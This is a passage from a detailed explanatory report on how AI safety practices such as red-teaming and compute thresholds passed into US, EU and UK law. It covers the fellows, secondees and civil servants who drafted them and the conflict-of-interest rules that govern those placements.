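# How AI safety practices pass into law through civil servants, fellows and secondees

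## The practices, the legal instruments and the people involved

AI safety practices are the methods that developers and researchers use to find out whether an artificial intelligence system could cause serious harm, and to limit that harm. The four that matter most for lawmaking are red-teaming, capability evaluation, compute thresholds and safety frameworks. All four began as working habits or proposals among technical people and had no legal force. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written versions of them into executive orders, statutes and codes of practice. These texts deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The people who brought these practices into the legal texts were not always government employees.

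### Four practices

Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that its developer can fix the flaws. Outside AI, a common example is a company paying its own staff to break into its network before a criminal does. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) noted that in AI the term had come to cover any programme that lets users try prompts to see which ones produce bad outputs. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that such testing need not involve a simulated attack.

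A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. It gives every model the same tasks and scores them the same way. Red-teaming overlaps with this in practice, but a red-teamer looks for any way to make the model fail. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 paper on measuring harmful capabilities, faults red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful text appears. They therefore don't show whether a person could have used the text or found the same thing with an ordinary web search. The paper proposes measuring "uplift" instead, meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it.

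A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training a model, above which legal duties apply. Training compute can be measured directly, unlike the danger a model will pose in use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point). Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both figures as proxies for capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) also uses 10^26, so a model can exceed the EU threshold without reaching California's. SB 53 counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run.

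A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter limits on release. The companies differ substantially in how they define these thresholds and test for them, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

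### Five legal instruments

The weakest instrument is the voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight such promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first promise was to carry out internal and external red-teaming. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Some of them may protect their weights well without publishing how,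 so the scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. But outsiders had little other evidence to judge the companies by, because the White House had set up no monitoring.

An executive order is a written directive from the president that mostly tells federal agencies what to do. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. A later president can revoke it with a signature. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions. The companies' promises outlasted the order, despite having less legal force, because the revocation did not apply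 to them.

An executive order can also set up a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 Trump signed one that directs agencies to agree a framework with developers for early government access to certain frontier models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

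Legislatures pass statutes, which can bind companies directly and last until a legislature amends or repeals them or a court strikes them down. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, according to the Congressional Research Service, as relayed in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Congress can override state statutes. An executive order generally cannot, even after Trump's December 2025 order against differing state rules on AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also reviews American state laws. The European Union's nearest equivalent to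 a statute is a regulation, such as the AI Act.

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to do something, such as how to run and record a test. Standards bodies write these specifications through committees that include companies and researchers, and can revise them without a legislature's approval. In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also publishes guidelines that often feed into standards. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a contract or a law refers to it. SB 53 refers to standards loosely, by requiring a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. When a committee finishes a new standard, it will therefore change what these companies have to account for without a vote by the California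 legislature.

Codes of practice fill in the detail of an existing law. The AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. The Code is voluntary and creates no new obligations, as the European Commission says, but signing it is more serious than making a promise to the White House because the underlying duties are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, while other companies must do so another way. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a safety framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*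 (2025). The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, a much lighter procedure than amending the Act.

### Who employs the people and who directs them

Job titles in this field are confusing, partly because a "fellow" and a "policy adviser" may do the same work in the same office. Civil servants, fellows and secondees differ in who employs them and who decides what they do each day.

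| Category | Employer | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| Career civil servant | A government department or agency, usually through changes of leadership | Agency managers, under the agency's political head |
| Political appointee | The government, normally for as long as the leader who made the appointment wants | That leader or a more senior appointee |
| Legislative staff | A legislature, or one of its members or committees | The member or committee chair |
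| Fellow | Varies; an outside programme arranges the placement and often pays the salary | The host office |
| Secondee | The home organisation, throughout a fixed term in government | The host agency |
| Outside adviser | A university, company or nonprofit, or self-employed | Nobody in government from day to day; officials set the question |

Civil servants, appointees and legislative staff are paid by the public and take instructions from public officials. Fellows and secondees take instructions from the same officials, but their pay, and often their next job, may come from somewhere else.

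Advisers can have more influence than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the European Code through three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and more than 1,600 written submissions. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and its June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it from outside the legislature.

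One person can hold posts in several of these categories over time. Jason Matheny was president of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, when he testified to a US Senate committee in March 2023. Before that he had worked in the White House, directed a research agency for the intelligence services and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

### The usual route into law

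In its full form the route has five steps:

1. A laboratory adopts a practice for its own reasons.
2. Researchers write the practice down, so that others can copy and criticise it.
3. Companies promise a government that they will follow it.
4. Officials draft it into an executive order, a guideline or a standard.
5. A legislature enacts it.

In the findings of SB 53, the California Legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", and complained that not all developers were reporting consistently. A duty is easier to pass when the largest companies it covers already claim to fulfil it, and supporters argued to senators that the bill's central requirement was in line with promises the companies had already made.

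Technical staff have different opportunities to influence a practice as it becomes law. They are the main actors inside laboratories and research groups. When companies make promises, engineers can advise on what is feasible, but executives and officials settle the terms. Specialists probably have the most influence when rules are drafted inside government. Richards found that an agency official or other executive officer usually writes the first draft of an executive order, and that other agencies then comment on it, commonly through at least three drafts. The president is rarely involved directly at this stage. A specialist who knows what a floating-point operation is may well settle a definition that nobody more senior reopens.

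Specialists have less influence in legislatures. Staff write bills and analyses and experts testify, but members bargain over the result. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Technical work resumes once a law is in force. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definition of a frontier model still fits and send recommendations to the legislature.

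Not every practice takes every step. Red-teaming followed the route closely. Companies promised it in July 2023, and Executive Order 14110 defined it that October. Compute thresholds skipped the promise. The July 2023 commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" but gave no figure, so the number first became official in the United States when officials put it in the order. In Europe the last two steps were reversed. Legislators passed the AI Act, and experts then worked out the detail in the Code. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as SB 53, and a state that borrows this much can manage with fewer specialists of its own.

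### Why governments look outside for expertise

The argument that governments do not know enough about AI is older than any of these laws. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, called governments "ill-equipped" to deal with the technology. Their example was an inquiry into Toyota cars that accelerated without the driver's intention, for which the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help examine the control systems. They thought federal expertise was scattered across too many agencies and was also too limited in total. Industry salaries far above government ones made the shortage hard to fix. They recommended a central commission on AI and robotics, faster hiring at competitive pay, and new ways of drawing on experts in companies and universities.

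Seven years later, Matheny told senators in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) that the expertise needed to assess AI was still "concentrated in the private sector". He proposed giving leading industry specialists security clearances and short-term and part-time federal appointments. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and again blamed pay.

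Better pay would solve only part of the problem. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that even an agency with skilled staff would not know how users behave, how companies adjust their systems after release or how companies weigh risks against each other. People learn these things by working at the company. Private companies also control the models, so an official who wants to test one before its release needs the developer's cooperation. Executive Order 14110 reflected this dependence. It directed the Secretary of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and to consult private AI laboratories and use "existing solutions" where possible.

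Dickinson, a law professor, draws a very different lesson from Brundage and Bryson's. He argues that because legislatures know so little about new technology, they should mostly leave it to general law and the courts. Part of his case rests on regulatory capture, in which regulation serves a particular group, often the regulated industry, over the public interest. This can happen without bribery. Officials who know that they lack expertise may seek it from the dominant companies, which then present their own habits as "best practices" that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

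## How technical specialists are placed in government, and under what rules

A government that is short of AI expertise can hire specialists, borrow them from another employer, or accept people whose salary someone else pays. The table compares the main ways of doing this in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The host office directs the work in almost every case, so the table omits supervision.

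| Channel | Who selects | Who pays | Length | Main conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment (US) | Receiving agency, by agreement with the home organisation | Home organisation, agency or both | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Federal ethics laws |
| Horizon Fellowship (US) | Horizon, then the host | Horizon | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term | Those of the host |
| TechCongress (US) | The programme, then a congressional office | The programme | About a year | House or Senate rules |
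| AAAS fellowships (US) | AAAS or a partner society, then the host | A scientific society or AAAS in Congress; usually the agency elsewhere | A year, often renewable in agencies | Those of the host |
| Direct federal employment | Agency | Agency | Permanent or fixed term | Federal ethics laws |
| Special government employment (US) | Agency | Agency, or nobody | Up to 130 days' work in any 365 | Federal ethics laws in a lighter form |
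| US Tech Force | Federal personnel office screens, agency chooses | Agency, while company stock may keep vesting | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Federal ethics laws |
| UK secondment | Department and home employer | Home employer, often with repayment by the department | Usually up to 2 years | Secondment agreement and civil service rules |
| UK specialist hire | Department | Department | Permanent or fixed term | Civil service rules |
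| EU seconded national expert | European Commission | Home employer, with Commission allowances | Up to 4 years, exceptionally 6 | Commission rules on secondment |
| EU AI Office specialist | European Commission | European Commission | Often fixed term | EU Staff Regulations |

Most of these specialists may draft whatever their host asks them to. Open Philanthropy told applicants to the programme that became the Horizon Fellowship that fellows in executive offices would write and edit policy documents, help coordinate between agencies and brief senior staff (*Technology Policy Fellowship*). A few placement schemes have limits. Tech Force members are supposed to stay out of policymaking posts, and congressional fellows should not do work that benefits their sponsor.

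### Ethics law in the US executive branch

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive-branch employees from taking part in official matters in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the employee's own. Employees with a conflict usually recuse themselves, meaning they stay out of the matter, but they can also sell the asset or seek a waiver. The ban covers contracts and court cases, and federal ethics regulations extend it to rules that focus on one industry. An official whose holding in an AI developer is too large to be exempt should therefore not help write a reporting requirement that applies only to AI developers.

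The criminal conflict-of-interest law, section 208, is about money and does much less to address beliefs. A nonprofit that wants strict AI rules usually earns nothing if it gets them, so section 208 will seldom require its employee to step aside from writing such rules. The same is true of a think tank that wants no AI rules. Critics of outside-funded fellows often call this kind of influence a conflict of interest, and in the ordinary sense of the term it may well be one.

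Section 209 bans outside pay for government work. Both the recipient and the paying organisation can face a fine or prison. The Justice Department looks for "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government service (*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt*, 2026). An outside payment that the person would have received without the government job is generally lawful.

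Special government employees are exempt from section 209. These are people an agency expects to use for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay, and the category exists so that agencies can consult experts who have other jobs. An AI researcher could advise an agency two days a week while staying on a company's payroll. Section 208 would still apply, and it could rule out much of the work the agency wanted a company researcher to do.

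Section 207 permanently bars former employees from representing someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they took part personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency.

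These restrictions do not stop anyone from taking a job at an AI company. The lifetime ban also usually does not cover work on a general rule, because such a rule does not involve specific parties. Conflict law is therefore weakest where a specialist's drafting is most likely to matter. For example, a mid-level official could write a compute threshold, join a developer that the threshold covers, and then argue with former colleagues about how it should apply, unless an ethics pledge or some other restriction prevented it.

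### IPA assignments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows agencies to borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits, but not from companies, which rules out for-profit AI laboratories. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A policy research institute could meet that test fairly easily.

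An agency that wants someone from a nonprofit also decides whether the nonprofit qualifies for the programme. It reviews the organisation's articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax status and activities, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). An agency's certification of a nonprofit is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, stopped certifying organisations in 1997 and does not approve individual assignments. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* encourages agencies to use the programme more.

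Managers are meant to initiate an assignment to meet a need, and the person assigned must have worked in a career position at the home organisation for at least 90 days. The person, the home organisation and the government agency then sign a written agreement covering duties, goals, pay, supervision and conflict-of-interest laws. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time. It also ends automatically if the person stops working for the home organisation, so a dispute with a nonprofit employer can end a government placement.

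The agency can bring the person in by appointment or on detail. An appointee goes on the federal payroll and becomes a federal employee for nearly all purposes. Someone on detail stays on the home organisation's payroll, and the agency makes up the difference if that salary is below the rate for the government job. The two organisations negotiate who bears the cost, and the agency may repay all, some or none of it. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should normally pay more. An arrangement in which the government pays nothing is legal, but seems somewhat at odds with that advice.

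Ethics law covers both arrangements. Under the U.S. Code, people on detail count as agency employees for the purposes of sections 207, 208 and 209, and of laws on financial disclosure, procurement and confidential information. That provision covers state and local government staff, and a separate clause extends the same treatment to people from universities and nonprofits. The home organisation's financial interests are therefore grounds for recusal. A professor on leave, however, may work on a general matter that affects universities as a class, provided it has no special effect on the professor's own university.

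The act governing details assumes that the home employer, an outside organisation, will keep paying people's salaries while they do government work. This can be reconciled with applying section 209 to people on detail if the agreed salary is lawful and a bonus for doing the government job is not.

The regulations do not limit what an assignee may draft. Under OPM guidance, assignees can lead a project, hand out tasks and set deadlines, but they cannot conduct a federal employee's annual review or start disciplinary action. After four continuous years, an assignee must return to the home organisation for at least 12 months before another assignment. OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent jobs, because it does not want the programme used for changing careers.

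The AI specialist Benjamin Buchanan used this route to work on AI in the Biden White House while on leave from Georgetown University, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study of the act, recounts that Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of agencies' assignments in early 2023, after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was funding government jobs.

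### Fellows in Congress

This act allows qualifying nonprofits to pay fellows who work in the president's administration, but it almost certainly doesn't cover fellows in Congress. Press accounts sometimes treat it as the legal basis for both. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* says the act allows nonprofits such as Horizon to pay fellows "working in Congress or in the president's administration".

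The act permits assignments to a "federal agency", which Congress defined with a list. The list includes legislative-branch bodies such as the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden, the Government Publishing Office, the Congressional Budget Office and the Architect of the Capitol, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or the offices of their members. OPM may add "similar agencies", but a senator's personal office is not much like the agencies listed, and the June 2026 text of the regulations named no congressional office.

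Each chamber of Congress has its own rules for fellows. Section 209 does not prevent sponsors from paying them, because it applies to the executive branch and independent agencies. The House Ethics Manual allows offices to take fellows from genuine educational programmes, with the sponsor paying. It warns offices against assigning work that benefits the sponsor directly or indirectly, apart from the fellow's own education.

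The Senate relies more on disclosure. Under Senate Rule 41, when someone with outside pay works in an office for more than four weeks, the supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who is paying and how much. Anyone who works full time for more than 90 days in a year without being a federal employee must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

These rules are hard to apply to AI fellows. If a foundation pays for a fellow because it thinks Congress should understand AI risk, and the fellow then helps write a bill on AI risk, it is unclear whether the foundation has benefited. It has gained no money, and the fellow has certainly learned something. The House rule makes most sense for a company that lends an employee to work on the company's own tax treatment. For a sponsor that wants to change policy, the answer depends largely on how the office interprets the word "benefit".

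### A Horizon fellow, from application to desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known fellowship for AI specialists. Its 2027 round is an example of how such placements work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the notice Horizon sent to universities, which sets out the terms.

Applications for Horizon's fellowship closed on 30 August 2026. Candidates answered written questions and went through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, with most offers due by the end of November. They did not need policy experience. They applied to one of three tracks (the executive branch, Congress or think tanks) and at one of three levels. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, can only go to think tanks. Standard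 fellows have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. The senior level, new in this round, is for people with about 12 years of experience, whom Horizon expects to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

Training runs from January to March 2027 and is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy.

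Matching takes place in April and May. The fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. The host office then chooses whom to take. Horizon reports that most fellows receive several offers and nearly all find a place. The host's choice limits Horizon's influence, because Horizon selects the pool of candidates but cannot install anyone in a Senate office on its own.

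Most fellows start work in the summer, close to a year after they applied. Horizon also advertises an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with government or policy experience into executive offices as soon as possible. From the first day of the placement, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs all the work. Standard and senior fellows stay for 12 months and junior fellows for six, and a second term is possible.

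For an executive-branch placement under the IPA, the act's regulations require the person placed to have spent 90 days in a career position with the sending organisation. A fellow who joined a nonprofit's payroll on the first day in the agency would not meet that requirement. The fellow would need to join the nonprofit earlier, have a different home employer or be placed under some other legal authority.

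A standard fellow in the 2027 round earns $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, for a total of $150,000 before any relocation money. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000 a year, and senior fellows start at $190,000. In 2023 most fellows received a base of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot. He said then that pay should not be so high that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

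Other fellowships pay less than Horizon. The American Political Science Association (APSA) gave its congressional fellows $66,000 for nine and a half months in 2025–26, or about $6,900 a month, according to APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*. A standard Horizon fellow's base pay is about $10,800 a month. Congressional offices pay nothing for either kind of fellow, so Horizon can offer them people they could not otherwise afford.

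The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in a job advert, *Senior Program Associate*, that more than 80 of its fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022. They worked in Congress, the White House, federal agencies and think tanks, mostly on AI and biotechnology. Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort so far.

Horizon also reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, a category that includes think tanks. This figure can't show how much difference the fellowship made, because Horizon selects people who want such careers and nobody has published a comparison with similar applicants it rejected. Founders Pledge assessed the programme for donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when Horizon had placed about 50 fellows. Founders Pledge was favourable overall but considered it too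 early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The fellows it interviewed did credit Horizon with influencing their decision to enter public service.

Horizon also funds people outside its fellowship. It will consider giving up to $100,000 to a participant in its Career Accelerator, a nine-month programme of mentoring and training, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*. Eligible uses include "unpaid or underpaid policy roles", which could cover an internship at a think tank. Using the money to top up a regular agency employee's salary would be much riskier, because section 209 exists to prevent that.

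Critics and supporters have long disputed Horizon's funding, mostly its early support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with strong views on AI risk. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes.

### Other American fellowships

TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress for about a year. Like Horizon, it selects and pays the fellows, and congressional offices then interview the ones they might want. It works only with Congress, so House and Senate rules govern all its placements.

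The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run science fellowships in Washington since the 1970s, mainly for people with doctorates. Host agencies usually fund the executive-branch fellows. AAAS or another scientific society pays the stipends of congressional fellows, but may have raised the money elsewhere. A group of AI fellows whom AAAS quickly placed in congressional offices had "substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia", according to a press story reposted on belfry.rip. A disclosure that names only the scientific society would omit these companies.

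AI safety fellows at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, work at FAS rather than in government. They write proposals and try to persuade officials to adopt them. More than 3,700 people applied to the wider fellowship programme in 2026, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

One of the outside proposals concerns Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early government access to frontier models. The order gives the National Security Agency a role in setting the classified tests and lets the agency's director decide which models meet the threshold. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres would run the tests and the director would still make the final decision. The proposal sets out a five-step procedure and a first-year budget of $30 million to $75 million, in enough detail that officials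 could copy much of it into an implementing document. The proposal's author is not a government employee, so no recusal rule applies.

### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for about two years. Its members are federal employees on federal pay. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) describes how that department uses it. Some candidates apply through a public website, while partner companies nominate others from their own staff through an industry track. All candidates take a technical test, have their experience reviewed and are interviewed. The Office of Personnel Management manages the screening, and the department's bureaus make the final choice. Most posts are at GS-14, a fairly senior grade. Appointments last up to two years, can be extended to a maximum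 of four, and give no right to a permanent job.

Hiring has been slower than planned. On 2 June 2026 OPM had 911 software engineers, data analysts and project managers ready for agencies to hire, according to *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026), a memorandum from OPM's director, Scott Kupor. Only about 60 people had started work that month. By November the number was about 500, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed lengthy onboarding and the rules that give preference to military veterans. The programme is still large by recent standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in its first year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

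Participants from companies take unpaid leave while they serve, so they formally remain company employees and may keep their unvested stock. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in instalments for as long as the person stays. Someone who resigned to join the government would usually lose the remaining instalments. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this "unworkable" because nearly everyone the programme wanted from industry would be paid this way.

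OPM asked the Justice Department whether the continuing instalments would break the ban on outside pay. In March 2026 the department answered that in general they would not. It considered a hypothetical employee of a large, publicly traded company who had received the award in December 2024 and joined the government in January 2026. It applied six factors, including whether the person could influence the government on the company's behalf and whether staff on other kinds of leave got the same benefit. The company had fixed the award before the government job came up, and the shares would have arrived in the same way during other leave, such as parental leave. The department concluded that the instalments were a reward for past work.

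The Justice Department attached conditions to its opinion. It advised companies to make any discretionary stock awards before deciding whom to nominate. New awards during government service could be unlawful, as could giving staff on government leave better health insurance than colleagues on comparable leave. The department also excluded start-ups and top executives from its analysis because their pay arrangements are less standard. Most importantly, it accepted OPM's assumptions that members would recuse themselves from anything affecting their company and would work on technology projects "and not in policymaking positions".

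Those assumptions don't fit the programme very well. OPM had told the Justice Department that the typical recruit was young and relatively inexperienced. But Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that an OPM spokesperson said the decision would mainly help the hundred or more managers coming from partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Department of Commerce, which also houses the government's main AI testing body, includes "governance frameworks" in the AI work that its Tech Force members may do. Writing the rules for how a department governs AI is much closer to policymaking than helping an office install software.

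Recusal is also difficult. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" there. An engineer from Nvidia may struggle to find a large federal AI project that could not affect Nvidia. The Commerce Department requires a detailed analysis of duties for each industry-track applicant. This is the right safeguard, but its value depends on how strictly ethics officials apply it.

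So far Tech Force looks more important for running government systems than for writing AI law, but its reach is growing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed OPM to expand the programme's hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. Kupor has promised more exchange programmes based on the same legal opinion. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs, Newhouse reported in November in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (2026). OPM says partner companies have agreed to help create paths into the private sector for Tech Force alumni.

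### Secondments and specialist hiring in the United Kingdom

British departments can recruit a specialist as a civil servant or borrow one on secondment. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires them to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows exceptions for temporary appointments and secondments, usually for up to two years. These exceptions let a department bring in an expert quickly, without a full competition.

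The home organisation continues to pay a secondee's salary, and the department may repay some or all of it. Private companies can send secondees, which they cannot do under the American IPA, so an AI developer could lend a researcher directly to the department that writes AI policy. The secondment agreement has to deal with problems such as access to confidential information and work that affects the home employer. Britain handles conflicts of interest mostly through codes of conduct, declarations of interests and employment terms, whereas the United States uses criminal law. The British approach is more flexible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether anyone is enforcing it.

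The Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that civil servants and people on inward secondment take after leaving government. The government can attach conditions to a new job for up to two years after the person leaves, including a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Until 2025 an advisory committee, ACOBA, handled the most senior cases, and critics complained for years that it could not punish anyone who ignored it.

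In October 2025 the government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised on the jobs people take after leaving government. Its work passed to the Civil Service Commission for senior civil servants and special advisers, and to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards for former ministers. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now be asked to repay their severance money. Little changes for technical specialists, because most are too junior for the Commission to consider their cases. Their own department still decides whether a move to an AI company needs conditions, and it may also be hoping to recruit from that company.

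### National experts and AI Office staff in the European Union

The European Commission borrows specialists as seconded national experts. Under its 2008 decision, they come mainly from national, regional or local administrations and from international organisations. The Commission can make exceptions, for instance for a university or an independent research body, but it does not use this route to borrow staff from companies. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission adds allowances for living in Brussels. A secondment initially lasts between six months and two years and can be renewed up to a total of four years, or six in exceptional cases.

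National experts assist the Commission's staff. They can prepare drafts and analysis, but they may not hold management posts or commit the Commission on their own authority. They must act only in the Commission's interest and take no instructions from their home government. This rule addresses their most likely conflict of interest, which is loyalty to their own country. An expert from a ministry that wants light legal obligations for its country's AI companies probably knows the ministry's position and will return to work there afterwards.

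The AI Office has also hired technology specialists directly. Many are contract agents, who work for the Commission on limited terms and are not permanent officials. The EU Staff Regulations, which apply to these agents with some adjustments, forbid them to handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. This rule expressly includes family and financial interests but is not limited to them. It is wider than section 208 and could cover a close tie to a campaigning organisation.

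Former staff must tell the Commission before they take a new job within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or impose conditions. An American official of the same rank could normally take such a job without asking permission, even if it related to a rule they had written.

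## How Executive Order 14110 was drafted

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the best-documented American case of outside specialists helping to write a legal text on AI. The main specialists worked at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House until 2022. By 2023 they were outside advisers, so the financial conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees did not cover their help with the order. RAND's drafts are not public, but its staff also testified to Congress that year, and readers can compare the testimony with the order.

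### The proposals of 2023

AI companies were discussing government oversight of large training runs before RAND's staff testified about it. In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", a position collected in *AI labs' statements on governance*. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to senators that the government consider licensing or registration.

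*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on 17 April, proposed requiring developers to get a licence to assemble a large cluster of advanced chips or build a frontier model. It also proposed security and testing requirements, and a narrow antitrust exemption so that rival developers could work together on safety. Luke Muehlhauser was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and worked at Open Philanthropy, which was about to become a major funder of RAND's AI work. He wrote that none of the ideas were original to him, and that experts had begun drafting details for most of them.

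Two days later, Matheny told a Senate subcommittee what the Department of Defense could do about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters. A bit operation is a smaller unit than the operations counted in the executive order, so his figure is not directly comparable with the order's. The Act dates from the Korean War and is best known for letting the president move government orders to the front of a factory's queue. It also lets the government demand information from industry, which offered a way to impose reporting duties without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

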